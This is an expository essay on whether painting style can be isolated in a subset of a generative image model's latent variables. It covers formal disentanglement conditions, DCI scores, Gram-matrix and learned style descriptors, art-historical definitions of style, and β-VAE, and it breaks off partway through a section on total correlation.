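# Does painting style correspond to a subset of a generative model's variables?

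## What would it mean for painting style to be a subset of a model's variables?

A generative model of images is a program that produces new pictures resembling its training pictures. Lists of numbers inside the model determine what each picture looks like, and any such number that is not itself a pixel is a latent variable. Researchers call the list for one picture its code, or representation, and the space of all possible codes the latent space. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual assumption that a picture arises in two steps. The latent variables first take their values, for instance which objects a scene contains and where they stand, and the picture is then generated from those values.

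A painting's style is how it is painted, and its content is what it depicts. Most experimenters label style by artist, movement or medium, although what these labels capture is open to dispute. The question is whether pictures can be encoded as numbers so that style depends on a few of the numbers and the rest of the picture depends on the others.

Three families of model matter here, and their latent variables are in different places. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which turns a picture into a code, and a decoder, which turns a code back into a picture. Strictly, the encoder produces a probability distribution over codes, and the mean of that distribution usually serves as the representation. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps the codes close to a simple distribution, so a code drawn at random from that simple distribution tends to decode to a plausible picture.

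A basic generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator, which turns a random list of numbers into a picture, and a discriminator, which estimates whether a picture is real or generated. Training sets the two against each other. A basic GAN has no encoder. *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space* (Schaerf, 2024) gives the most common length of the list as around 512 numbers.

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, guided by a written prompt in text-to-image systems. It has no single code because each step has its own latent space. Researchers have looked for meaningful structure in one internal layer, which usually holds 1,280 × 8 × 8 = 81,920 numbers, about 160 times as many as the GAN's list. As Schaerf points out, these numbers also keep a spatial layout, in 1,280 maps of eight by eight cells. A property that covers the whole canvas,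 as style mostly does, may therefore appear in many cells at once, which makes "a few variables" harder to define for a diffusion model than for a GAN.

### Where the hope comes from

This hope is older than any of the three families. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in their widely read review *Representation Learning*, observe that complex data arise from many interacting sources. A photograph, for example, depends on the lights, the shapes of the objects and the materials of their surfaces, and a shadow across an object can look like an edge. Each property in which pictures differ is called a factor of variation. They argue that a good representation disentangles these factors, so that its users don't have to work out the interactions again.

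Bengio and colleagues distinguish disentangling from invariance. A code that is invariant to lighting has discarded the lighting, which suits a task where lighting is irrelevant. But the designer of a representation seldom knows all the tasks it will serve, so they recommend disentangling as many factors as possible while discarding as little information as is practical. For paintings, a disentangled code would serve both software that finds ships, which can ignore style, and software that identifies the painter, which needs it.

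Two parts of the original argument are weaker when applied to painting. Bengio and colleagues suppose that different factors tend to change independently of each other, but painters in a movement often favour certain subjects, so style and subject tend to change together. They also expected models to learn to separate the factors from very large amounts of unlabelled data, though they left open which training objective would achieve this. A later theorem shows that unlabelled data alone cannot guarantee the separation.

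Suppose that coordinates 3, 7 and 12 of a model's code carried the style of a picture and nothing else. A curator could then sort a collection by style using only those three numbers for each picture. There is only poor evidence that a style classifier would also need fewer labelled examples because it could ignore the other coordinates. In their experiments, Locatello and colleagues could not confirm that more disentangled codes let a classifier learn from less data.

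The more obvious use is editing. To repaint a harbour scene in a Cubist style, one would copy coordinates 3, 7 and 12 from a Cubist picture's code into the harbour scene's code and run the generator again, and the boats would stay where they were.

A less familiar motive comes from writing on how to convey human wishes to machines. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, starts from the premise that what people value is a function of latent variables in their own model of the world. The conceptual difficulty is then mainly in specifying which variables are meant. A short LessWrong text on *the pointers problem* uses the example of a chair in a person's model of the world, which something has to connect to the chair in reality. Painting style is a modest instance of the same difficulty. Someone who asks for a picture "in the manner of Monet" has a property in mind but probably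 cannot define it. If an image model had a matching set of coordinates, the person could name those instead of giving a definition. Otherwise, they would have to rely on words and examples.

### A formal statement, and why reading is not controlling

Let z be the code of a picture, S a set of coordinates and T all the remaining ones, so that z splits into z_S and z_T. Let g be the generator, which turns a code into a picture. Suppose also an ideal judge who can report, for any picture, its style and everything else about it. The hope is that there are a code z and a set S with these properties:

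- *Readability.* The style of a picture is a function of z_S alone.
- *Restrictiveness.* New values for z_S, with z_T held fixed, change only the style: everything else is the same in g(z_S, z_T) and g(z′_S, z_T).
- *Consistency.* New values for z_T, with z_S held fixed, leave the style as it was: style is the same in g(z_S, z_T) and g(z_S, z′_T).

The terms restrictiveness and consistency come from Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*. Their judge is an "oracle encoder", and each condition requires the expected squared difference between its two outputs to be zero. They sample the new values from the model conditional on the coordinates held fixed, so the definition still applies when factors are correlated, as subject and style are in most collections. They say a set of coordinates disentangles a factor when it is both restrictive and consistent.

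Both conditions are needed to rule out trivial answers. If S contained every coordinate, style would be readable from it and consistency would hold because nothing would be left to change, but restrictiveness would fail because changing the whole code changes the whole picture. If S contained no coordinates, restrictiveness would hold trivially and consistency would fail. Shu and colleagues show that in general neither condition implies the other, and that consistency for S is the same condition as restrictiveness for T. A claim about the style variables therefore always implies that changing the content variables must not change the style.

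Readability needs separate treatment because style can be readable from variables that the model does not use to produce it. Suppose every harbour in a collection is Impressionist and every portrait is Cubist. A coordinate that records only the subject then predicts the style without error, but changing it replaces the harbour with a face. A code may also contain a copy of the style information that the decoder does not use. The style can be read from this copy, but altering the copy has no effect on the picture.

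Conversely, a variable can affect only style without fully determining it. Suppose the roughness of the brushwork equals z_3 + z_5, and z_5 also moves the horizon. Changing z_3 alters only the brushwork, so z_3 makes a good slider. But knowing z_3 isn't enough to tell how rough the brushwork is, and any edit to z_5 changes the roughness too.

When a model generates pictures from freely chosen codes, readability and consistency are equivalent, because a style that never changes with z_T must be a function of z_S alone. They are not equivalent when an encoder computes the codes from an existing collection in which some combinations never occur. Much of the evidence about image models comes from such collections. If a classifier can recover the style from a model's internal values, the style is readable for that collection. Testing for control requires an intervention, in which the experimenter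 changes an internal value while the model generates a picture and observes the effect on the picture.

### Four pictures and a rotation

Four paintings could show a harbour and an orchard, each in an Impressionist and a Cubist style. We can code content as −1 for the harbour and +1 for the orchard, and style as −1 for Impressionist and +1 for Cubist. Rotating the four points by 45 degrees about the origin gives the new coordinates u = (content − style)/√2 and v = (content + style)/√2.

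| Picture | Code (content, style) | Rotated code (u, v) |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour, Impressionist | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |
| Harbour, Cubist | (−1, +1) | (−1.41, 0) |
| Orchard, Impressionist | (+1, −1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Orchard, Cubist | (+1, +1) | (0, 1.41) |

The rotation loses no information. It preserves the distances between the pictures, and we can recover the old values as content = (u + v)/√2 and style = (v − u)/√2. A decoder that first undoes the rotation would produce the same four pictures.

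We can try to transfer style by swapping one coordinate between the Impressionist harbour and the Cubist orchard. In the original code, swapping the style coordinate changes the harbour from (−1, −1) to (−1, +1), which is the Cubist harbour, and makes the orchard Impressionist. In the rotated code, both pictures have u = 0, so swapping u does nothing. Swapping v turns each picture into the other, changing both subject and style.

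Swapping u between the two harbours gives the Impressionist one the code (−1.41, −1.41), which corresponds to a content of −2 and a style of 0. This is a sort of exaggerated harbour in a style midway between Impressionist and Cubist, and none of the four pictures has that code. The Cubist harbour moves to (0, 0), which is midway between the two subjects and the two styles.

Style is still editable after the rotation. Adding (−1.41, +1.41) to the rotated code of either Impressionist picture gives the code of its Cubist counterpart. This edit changes two coordinates by fixed amounts, whereas the edit before the rotation changed only one.

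Statisticians have long known this as the rotation problem in factor analysis. *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) explains when it arises. If the data depend on a linear combination of factors whose distribution is spherically symmetric, meaning it looks the same from every angle, one can recover the factors only up to a rotation. The standard normal distribution, a common choice for the codes of a VAE, has this symmetry.

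### Four claims of different strength

The example makes it easier to separate four claims that people make when they say that a model "has" a variable for style.

The strongest version of the claim is that style is one coordinate. Even much simpler properties may not fit in one. Eastwood and Williams trained several models on computer-generated images of a teapot that varied in colour, elevation and azimuth, the horizontal angle of view. Azimuth runs round a circle, so a single number cannot track it without a jump somewhere. The model with the tidiest code, a GAN variant called InfoGAN, used three code variables for azimuth, and the others used more. Styles do not form even a circle, and it is hard to think of one scale on which Impressionism, Cubism and the Japanese woodblock print would each have a natural place.

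The claim that style is a subset of the model's variables no longer requires style to be a single number, but leaves the rest of the formal statement unchanged. Researchers have disagreed about whether this still counts as disentanglement. According to *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018), most recent methods at the time, and most scores, assumed one dimension per factor, while many other methods allowed several. The paper's own definition allows several, so colour, for instance, may occupy one dimension (hue) or three (red, green and blue).

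A weaker claim is that style is a direction (a weighted combination of coordinates) or a subspace (the set of all combinations of several directions). Higgins and colleagues define disentanglement in terms of subspaces. They require the space of codes to split into independent subspaces, each of which changes under only one kind of transformation, but the subspaces need not line up with the axes. By that definition, the rotated code of the four pictures is as disentangled as the original. Schaerf also uses "disentanglement" for finding directions. Her example is InterfaceGAN, which fits a boundary between the codes of mainly blue pictures and the codes of other pictures, then takes the direction that crosses it toward the blue group. Adding that direction to any code should give a bluer picture.

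If style corresponds to a subspace rather than a subset of coordinates, we also have to specify which other subspace holds the content, because many different subspaces could complete the space. A subset of coordinates doesn't require this choice, since everything else is just the remaining coordinates. Finding a direction along which style changes but content does not tests only restrictiveness. It doesn't identify the complementary subspace, along which content changes but style does not.

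A final claim is that style has a location in the network, such as a layer, a block (a group of consecutive layers) or, in a diffusion model, a denoising step. This typically means that intervening there affects style more than content.

A single coordinate is a subset with one member, and a subset of coordinates spans a subspace, so each of these claims implies the next. The reverse fails in the rotated code, where style is a direction but no proper subset of {u, v} carries it. A claim about where style is located neither implies these claims nor follows from them. A layer may hold tens of thousands of numbers, and we can know that style responds to interventions there without knowing which numbers matter or whether content passes through the same ones. We can also know which coordinates at a generator's input control style without knowing at which layer they take effect.

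How much the subset claim asserts also depends on which codes the words "there is a code" allow. Anyone who knows the style subspace and its companion can choose new axes that match them, which makes style a subset of the coordinates in the new code. If any reversible recoding were allowed, someone with a label for every picture could write the style into the first coordinate. The claim has content only when it concerns the coordinates that a trained model already uses, or those that a stated procedure finds without having the answer built in.

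### Measuring how far a code falls short

Eastwood and Williams proposed three scores, for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, known together as DCI. To compute them, one trains a regressor, or probe, to predict each factor from the code, using data whose true factors are known. A table R then records how important each coordinate is to these predictions, with the entry R_ij giving the importance of coordinate i for predicting factor j. For a linear probe, this importance is the size of the weight on that coordinate.

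Disentanglement is the degree to which each coordinate carries information about at most one factor. The score for coordinate i is D_i = 1 − H(P_i), where the shares P_ij are the entries in row i of R divided by their sum. The entropy H measures how spread out the shares are, from 0 when one factor has the whole share to 1 when all factors have equal shares. The overall score D is an average of the D_i weighted by each coordinate's importance, so a coordinate that is useless for prediction hardly affects it.

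Completeness is the degree to which a single coordinate carries each factor. The same calculation along the columns gives C_j, which is 1 minus the entropy of the coordinates' shares in predicting factor j. Informativeness is how well the probe predicts the factors. Eastwood and Williams reported it as an error. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022), an extension of the framework, reversed the scale so that 1 is the best value.

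In the original code for the four pictures, the content probe uses only the content coordinate and the style probe uses only the style coordinate. Each row and column of R therefore has one non-zero entry, and D = C = I = 1. In the rotated code, the formulas that recover content and style give u and v weights of equal size (0.71). Each share is therefore one half, the entropy is 1, and D = C = 0. Informativeness is still 1 because the prediction is exact. Eastwood and colleagues point out more generally that a linear probe can recover linearly mixed factors perfectly from a code with the worst possible disentanglement score.

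The scores fall quickly with rotation. A rotation of only 10 degrees gives shares of about 0.85 and 0.15, and D drops to 0.39. A code can therefore get a middling score even when its factors are intact and nearly aligned with the axes.

Completeness is also stricter than the subset claim requires. Suppose a code has twelve coordinates, and three of them carry style equally and carry nothing else. Each of the three has D_i = 1, as the claim requires, but the completeness score for style is 1 − log 3/log 12, or about 0.56. Because painting style has many aspects, the relevant evidence is high disentanglement among the coordinates that predict it, and low completeness alone is not an objection.

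Eastwood and colleagues add a score for explicitness, which is high when a simple probe can extract all the available information. When the simplest probe is linear, perfect informativeness and explicitness mean that the code matches the true factors up to an invertible linear transformation, which corresponds to the claim about directions and subspaces. Matching single coordinates to single factors also requires perfect disentanglement and completeness.

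All of these scores measure what a probe can predict from a code. To find out what the code controls, an experimenter still has to intervene on it. The scores also depend on the probe. In the teapot experiment, the code from principal components analysis, a classical linear method, scored 0.29 for disentanglement with a linear probe and 0.50 with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The VAE's score rose from 0.67 to 0.86 with the same change of probe. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) used a third kind of probe, gradient boosted trees, so scores from different papers are not directly comparable.

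The greater obstacle for painting is the need for true factors. Eastwood and Williams had them because they rendered the teapots themselves, sampling each angle and colour value independently. According to *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025), the strict definition of disentanglement often applies only to toy datasets with predefined factors. Researchers studying StyleGAN, a widely used GAN, have worked around this by getting the labels from trained classifiers. Paintings are usually labelled by artist or movement, and a score for "style" can measure style only as well as those labels describe it.

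## What counts as painting style?

The formal statement relied on an ideal judge who can report the style of any picture. Experimenters have to use a label, a formula or an expert's opinion instead, and which properties of a painting count as style depends on which of these they use.

Art historians use the word "style" in two senses, according to *The Shape of Art History in the Eyes of the Machine* (Elgammal, Mazzone and colleagues, 2018). It can mean one person's manner, such as Rembrandt's, or the characteristics that a group of works share, as in Impressionism. The art historian Meyer Schapiro covered both senses when he defined style as the form, and sometimes also the expression and other qualities, that stay constant in the art of an individual or a group (quoted in *Content-Style Disentangled Representation for Controllable Artistic Image Stylization and Generation*, Ma, Zhang and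 colleagues, 2024).

Style can also mean medium, since oil and watercolour leave different marks whoever the painter is. Ma and colleagues collected 146,547 artworks from the website WikiArt and recorded the artist (2,789 names), the style or movement (209), the medium (184) and the genre (63). They joined fields like these into one "style description" per picture. For example, the description of a bridge scene by Vasily Sadovnikov lists its style as Realism and its genre as cityscape. But a cityscape is a subject, so a model that learns style from these descriptions also learns some content.

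A single painter can work in several styles. Picasso's work ranged from realism through Cubism to Surrealism, as Walton and Harth (2026) point out in *Conducting Stylistic Analysis of Paintings through an Art-History Agent*, so the style of one of his paintings can differ considerably from "the style of Picasso". *MegaStyle++* (2026) similarly notes that pictures sharing the usual labels of artist, genre or medium still differ substantially in the finer details of style.

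An artist's style and a movement's style are also easy to confuse in an experiment. Researchers usually test a movement classifier on a random split of a collection, so the training data includes other works by the painters in the test set. The classifier can then do well by recognising the painter. An earlier classifier cited in *Style or Signature?* (2026) could match works to their artist for 89.3% of 372 WikiArt artists. *Style or Signature?* removed this shortcut by holding out all of an artist's works at once, and found that movement classification was more fragile than the random split had shown. A variable that seems to encode Cubism may therefore encode the habits of a few Cubists.

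### Where style overlaps with subject matter

*Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Gupta et al., 2024) defines style as the global characteristics of an image that people identify with an artist or movement. It lists colour, brushwork, composition and perspective. All four also depend on what the picture shows. The blue in a harbour scene comes partly from the painter's palette and partly from the water. Painters are more likely to use short, broken strokes for foliage than for a bare wall. Perspective requires depicted space, which a purely abstract canvas may lack.

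Composition is the hardest case. Walton and Harth describe paintings with a dictionary of 1,000 recurring visual features, one of which stands for low horizons, billowy clouds and landscapes. It is strongest in works by the Dutch painter Cuyp and by Richard Wilson, a Welsh painter of the following century who collected Cuyp's work. The low horizon is plausibly a stylistic trait that passed from one painter to the other, but it is also part of what the paintings depict, because changing it would rearrange the landscape.

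Some art historians count the choice of subject as part of style. In *Learning Portrait Style Representations*, Shaik, Bucher and colleagues (2020) argue that Cézanne's decision to paint Mont Sainte-Victoire or the card players matters as much to his style as how he painted them. They also object to treating brushwork as the core of style, because many early oil painters, including Jan van Eyck, tried to hide their brushstrokes.

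If they are right that a new subject can itself be a change of style, the consistency condition may fail, because it requires style to stay the same when the content variables change. We could move the subject variables into the style set S, but then editing the style could replace the harbour with a mountain, and a style slider is meant to leave the subject unchanged.

The essay *Style-Aware Generative Models* defines style more broadly still. It treats a style as a package with a place in history, including techniques, images, names, rivalries, institutions and the artists who adopted it. Under this definition, a canvas from 1910 and one from 2026 could look the same but differ in style, and no code computed from the pixels alone could tell them apart. The essay therefore proposes training models on the dates of artworks as well as their appearance.

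### Style as a statistic of texture

A much narrower definition has had more influence on computer vision. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, took VGG, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, and computed style from its internal activity. Each layer of the network applies a set of filters to the picture. A filter responds wherever its pattern occurs, for instance a patch of blue or a horizontal edge, and its responses at all positions make up a feature map, or channel. If F_ik is the response of filter i at position k, the layer's Gram matrix has the entries

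G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk.

The entry adds up the products of two filters' responses at each position. It is large when both filters respond strongly in the same places.

Suppose a layer has only two channels and four positions, with these responses:

| Channel | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: blue | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2: horizontal strokes | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

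The entries of the Gram matrix are then:

- G_11 = 2² + 2² + 0² + 1² = 9
- G_22 = 0² + 1² + 3² + 3² = 19
- G_12 = G_21 = 2·0 + 2·1 + 0·3 + 1·3 = 5

If we shuffle the positions so that the columns come in the order bottom left, top left, bottom right, top right, the channels become (0, 2, 1, 2) and (3, 0, 3, 1). G_12 = 0 + 0 + 3 + 2 = 5, as before, and the other entries are still 9 and 19. Shuffling only reorders the terms in each sum, so no shuffle can change the matrix.

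However, we have to rearrange both channels in the same way. If we reverse only the second one, to (3, 3, 1, 0), G_12 rises from 5 to 12, because the blue areas now have strong horizontal strokes. The Gram matrix thus records which features occur together, but not where. *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer* (2017) explains why this is true in general. Matching two pictures' Gram matrices reduces a distance between their distributions of filter responses, and those distributions don't record position.

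The Gram matrix therefore describes texture well but composition poorly. Filters in higher layers cover larger patches of the picture, so Gatys and colleagues combine five layers to capture larger structures. Even so, they write that the result contains the texture "but not the global arrangement". This definition of style largely leaves out a Cubist way of dividing up a whole canvas, or a preference for low horizons. *Improving the Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2016) found that the method worked very well for repetitive styles but otherwise often failed to transfer style as people expected.

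An even simpler definition keeps only the mean and standard deviation of each channel. *Style Transfer* (Zhang and Tang, 2025) describes it as the basis of a faster technique, adaptive instance normalisation. In the example, reversing only the second channel changes neither its mean nor its standard deviation. The style therefore stays the same by this definition but changes by the Gram definition, although both definitions come from the same branch of research and use the same network.

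To repaint a photograph, Gatys and colleagues start from an image of random noise and adjust its pixels to approximately match the photograph's responses in one higher layer and the painting's Gram matrices in five layers. Matching the responses preserves the photograph's content. They used this method to render a riverfront in Tübingen in the style of van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. They call the two representations separable because one can manipulate them independently, but concede that content and style "cannot be completely disentangled", since usually no image matches both exactly.

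Successful style transfer of this kind is not an example of style corresponding to a subset of variables, because the Gram matrix is computed from the same responses that represent content. Within any one layer, the responses F_ik determine every Gram matrix entry G_ij, so there is no separate set of style numbers that could change while the responses stay fixed. The Gram matrix is also large, with 131,328 distinct entries for a layer with 512 channels.

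### Learned descriptors of style

Instead of choosing a formula, one can train a network to produce a style embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for two pictures in the same style and dissimilar otherwise. The training pictures should share a style and nothing else, but such pictures are rare. *ALADIN-NST* (Ruta, Canet Tarrés and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem in an existing collection that people had sorted by style. One group of pictures in pastel showed only interiors, and a group of vector drawings showed only faces. A network trained on such groups could learn to match the subjects and still appear to have learned the styles.

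Ruta and colleagues therefore generate their training data. They pick a random style picture and use automatic style transfer to apply its style to two unrelated content pictures, which produces two images with the same style and different content. They train the network to give these two images similar embeddings, and to give different embeddings to images made from other style pictures. Because the content is random, it doesn't help the network find the matching image. Two million style pictures and two million content pictures allow about four trillion combinations. They use three transfer methods so that the network doesn't just learn the visual flaws of one. Each embedding has 1,024 numbers.

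The test used 40,000 images, made by applying 400 new styles to 100 new content pictures. The images were ranked by how similar their embeddings were to that of a query image. The score was mean average precision, which is 100 when all the correct images come first. For finding images with the same style, ALADIN-NST scored 85.6 on average, against 48.9 for an earlier model, ALADIN. For finding images with the same content, where a low score is better, it scored 1.5 against ALADIN's 6.2. A random ranking would score about 1.0 for content, since about one image in a hundred has the same content, so by this measure hardly any content remains in ALADIN-NST's embedding.

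ALADIN-NST's test images come from the same style transfer methods as its training images, so style here means whatever those methods copy from one picture to another. Ruta and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Style transfer keeps the layout of the content picture, so most of what an art historian would call composition counts as content.

Another of their experiments suggests that the words people use to describe style sometimes describe content too. They used the embeddings to predict tags taken from human descriptions of style. ALADIN-NST scored 0.329, an older embedding that contains more content information scored 0.352, and the two together scored 0.415. Ruta and colleagues suspect this is because tags such as "fashion photography" and "interior design" describe both a look and a subject.

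Somepalli and colleagues trained on real pictures, which they labelled automatically by searching the captions of 12 million web images for the names of artists, movements and media. After removing duplicates, they had 511,921 images with 3,840 different tags. Training draws together the embeddings of images that share a tag, and those of two altered versions of the same image. In this kind of training, the alterations usually include blurring and colour changes, which teach a network to ignore style. (In some theorems about such training, "style" means whatever changes within a pair.) Somepalli and colleagues used only flips, rotations and resizing.

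They tested the descriptor on 80,096 WikiArt pictures by 1,119 artists. For each query picture, they checked whether the most similar picture in a database was by the same artist, which would happen by chance 0.09% of the time. Their larger model succeeded for 64.6% of the queries, compared with 59.4% for CLIP and 25.9% for Gram matrices. CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions, and they used it as the starting point for their model. Many of the errors were between artists in the same movement. For example, the model confused Monet with Loiseau and Sisley, all Impressionists who painted many landscapes. It also confused Picasso with Braque.

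These figures show that the descriptor identifies painters, but not that it does so by style alone. Somepalli and colleagues split the pictures at random, so an artist's favourite subjects appear in both the queries and the database. They also tested images that Stable Diffusion 2.1, a text-to-image model, generated in the style of named artists. When the prompt specified no subject, the nearest picture in their training collection carried the artist's name for 24.5% of the images. When the prompt also asked for a woman, a house or a dog, this fell to 10.8%, 6.4% and 4.9% respectively. The descriptor may have relied partly on subject matter. Alternatively, as Somepalli and colleagues propose, the generator may imitate artists less well when they seldom painted the requested subject. Their study found that when the prompt asked for a dog, similarity fell less for painters of more varied subjects.

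*StyleDecoupler* (2026) still describes style as deeply entangled with semantic content in modern neural representations. *Contrastive-Augmented Flow Matching for Style-Content Disentanglement* (2026) reports that the style embeddings of an earlier method, SCFlow, retained some information about the objects in the picture.

### How many dimensions does a movement need?

Elgammal and colleagues studied style through art movements. They trained several image classifiers on 76,921 WikiArt paintings with 20 style labels, from the Early Renaissance to Pop Art. They added two narrower layers, of 1,024 and 512 units, before the final classification to make the internal representation easier to interpret. To examine what the networks had learned, they applied principal components analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the networks' responses to 1,485 other paintings.

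| Network | Components for 95% of variance, original | With narrower layers | Accuracy, original | With narrower layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 201 | 9 | 58.2% | 58.3% |
| VGGNet | 55 | 7 | 60.1% | 62.8% |
| ResNet | 491 | 6 | 63.7% | 60.2% |

These networks had first learned to recognise objects in photographs. Versions trained only on paintings gave similar counts, with at most ten components after the change. Elgammal and colleagues conclude that having few underlying factors is an intrinsic property of art history. They found similar counts for 62,000 dated paintings from WikiArt, though these largely overlap with the training set.

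The table shows only that a few directions suffice to sort paintings into 20 movements with about 60% accuracy. A network that had to reproduce the paintings might need many more. The number of components also depends heavily on the architecture, since AlexNet classified equally well with 201 and with 9. It depends on the number of labels too, because a classifier with 20 possible answers can use at most 19 independent directions in the layer before it.

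To interpret the components, Elgammal and colleagues turned to Heinrich Wölfflin, who distinguished Renaissance from Baroque art by five pairs of visual principles. Ghildyal, Wang and Liu (2025), in *WP-CLIP*, explain them roughly as follows:

- *Linear or painterly:* clear outlines, or softer boundaries with an emphasis on colour and texture.
- *Planar or recessional:* an emphasis on the flat surface, or an illusion of depth.
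- *Closed or open:* a self-contained picture, or one that seems to continue beyond its edges.
- *Multiplicity or unity:* distinct figures and objects, or forms and colours that blend into a whole.
- *Absolute or relative clarity:* sharp detail throughout, or objects that depend on atmosphere and context.

Art historians rated 1,000 of the paintings on these scales. In every network, the first component correlated most with planar versus recessional (0.37 to 0.53, ignoring the sign) and the second with linear versus painterly (0.26 to 0.48). These correlations are moderate, and even the strongest leaves over 70% of the variance in the ratings unexplained. Elgammal and colleagues also observe that the first component seems to separate figurative from non-figurative art, which is at least partly a difference in content.

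The correlation with date is stronger and more surprising, since the networks never received dates. In a plot of AlexNet's first two components, the paintings run clockwise from the Renaissance through the Baroque and Impressionism to abstraction and Pop Art. Position around this circle correlated with the year of creation at 0.69, and the correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.77 across all the networks. A direction that separates styles may therefore also reflect other things that changed over the centuries, such as clothing and buildings.

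Wölfflin's five scales are not a complete set of style variables either. In every network, one of the first five components had almost no linear correlation with any of the scales. One of these components separated Impressionism from Post-Impressionism.

Ghildyal and colleagues used a smaller version of CLIP to place pictures on each scale by comparing them with words such as "linear" and "painterly". The correlations with human ratings were close to zero, between −0.06 and 0.06. Further training on 1,000 rated paintings raised them to between 0.30 and 0.57. The initial failure may come from how CLIP represents the words, not from what it encodes about the pictures. Still, an embedding can be good at finding an artist's other works, as CLIP was for Somepalli and colleagues, without providing a usable scale for the concepts art historians use to describe them.

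### An art historian's judgement

Shaik and colleagues used a professional art historian's judgements of style instead of formulas or category labels. They collected 6,886 portraits and grouped each one with two others chosen at random. The art historian marked which of the two was closer in style to the first. The researchers then used these judgements in training to pull the first portrait's embedding toward that of the closer match and away from that of the other.

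The study compared four models: a VAE trained on the portraits and the VGG network trained on photographs, each with and without the art historian's judgements. VGG with the judgements was the best at identifying a painting's artist from its nearest neighbours in a test set with 943 artists. In the VAE, moving from the code for a Rembrandt self-portrait to the code for van Gogh's *Portrait of Postman Roulin* produced new portraits in intermediate styles only when training had included the judgements.

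Restricting the collection to portraits holds the subject roughly constant, but some content remains. In the example Shaik and colleagues illustrate, the original VGG network relied on background elements such as trees. After training on the judgements, its attention in the less similar portrait shifted to the sitter's pose and clothing, which they take as evidence that the model had learned something about style. Most people would call pose and clothing content in a text-to-image system. The evidence is thin, since each portrait has only one comparison and much of the analysis relies on visual inspection, but there is clearly disagreement about what counts as style.

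### A different judge, a different answer

Suppose that coordinates 3, 7 and 12 of a model change the palette and brushwork but not the layout. They could be exactly the style coordinates as measured by ALADIN-NST, but they would miss pose and dress, which the art historian's comparisons include. A coordinate that flattened the depicted space would greatly affect the movement classifiers' results, but would probably count as content under a definition based on style transfer. Restrictiveness and consistency depend on both the model and the definition of style, so an experiment that establishes them for one definition does not establish them for the others.

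The definitions also differ in the size of the style set: 6 to 10 components, 1,000 dictionary features, or the 1,024 numbers in an ALADIN-NST embedding. These sizes reflect choices of architecture and labelling as much as anything about painting, and none is a count of the variables a generator needs. But style includes palette, brushwork, depth and outline, so there is no obvious reason for it to fit into three or four numbers.

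The subset claim could still be true if the style set were large, but the set would be easy to miss. If brushwork depended a little on each of twenty coordinates, an experimenter who changed them one at a time might see almost no effect. They would have to change the right twenty together to see the style change.

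## Can unlabelled images reveal the right variables?

Style labels are disputed and expensive to collect, so a method that could separate style from content using images alone would be useful. Most attempts have kept the VAE and changed its training objective.

### Making information expensive

The best-known variant is β-VAE, which Irina Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017. For each picture x, training maximises

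E_q(z|x)[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

Here q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution over codes for the picture, and p(x|z) is the probability that the decoder assigns to the picture given the code z. The first term is therefore high when codes from the encoder lead to accurate reconstructions. In the second term, p(z) is the prior, a simple distribution that the codes should resemble, usually standard normal in every coordinate. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary VAE.

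The second term penalises information. For each coordinate, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the decoder receives μ plus random noise of size σ. The penalty for that coordinate is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). If μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every picture, the penalty is zero, but the coordinate is pure noise and carries no information. A coordinate with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 carries quite precise information, and its penalty is 2.3 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With β = 4 the penalty rises to 9.2 nats, so the coordinate is worth using only if it improves the reconstruction by more than that.

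Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, propose an explanation for why this should separate factors. When training penalises information in the code, the codes of different pictures overlap, and a code for one picture is sometimes decoded as another. These errors do the least damage if neighbouring codes belong to similar pictures, so the code comes to vary smoothly with the picture. Smoothness alone would still allow the coordinates to be rotated relative to the factors. But factors also differ in how much they matter for reconstruction, so each needs a different level of precision. The encoder can set a separate noise level only along each coordinate axis, so it can allocate precision most efficiently if each factor has its own coordinate.

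One example uses pictures of a blurred spot that varies only in its horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary VAE spread the two factors over four coordinates, and at some points a small change in the code made the spot jump. With β = 150, the model used two coordinates and the spot moved smoothly.

In another experiment, Burgess and colleagues gave a simplified model the true factors of dSprites, a data set of small white shapes on a black background, and gradually increased how much information it could pass to the decoder. At 3.1 nats the reconstructions showed only the shape's position. Its size appeared by 7.3 nats, its identity by 15.4 and its rotation by 23.8. Position came first because drawing a shape a few pixels from its true place makes the reconstruction very inaccurate.

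The same reasoning is discouraging for painting style. A model with limited capacity would probably encode brushwork late or leave it out, because a reconstruction with the wrong brushwork would have a fairly small pixel error if its large areas of light and dark were right. It should encode palette more readily, because palette affects the colour of many pixels at once. A higher β also blurs reconstructions, and the lost detail includes much of what distinguishes one painter's hand from another's.

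### Penalising dependence between coordinates

The β-VAE charge can be split into parts. Averaged over all pictures, it equals

I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ ∏_j q(z_j)) + Σ_j KL(q(z_j) ‖ p(z_j)).

I(x; z) is the information the code carries about the picture, and q(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole collection. The middle part is the total correlation, which compares q(z) with the distribution the codes would have if every coordinate varied independently. It is zero exactly when the coordinates are independent. The last part compares the distribution of each coordinate with its prior.

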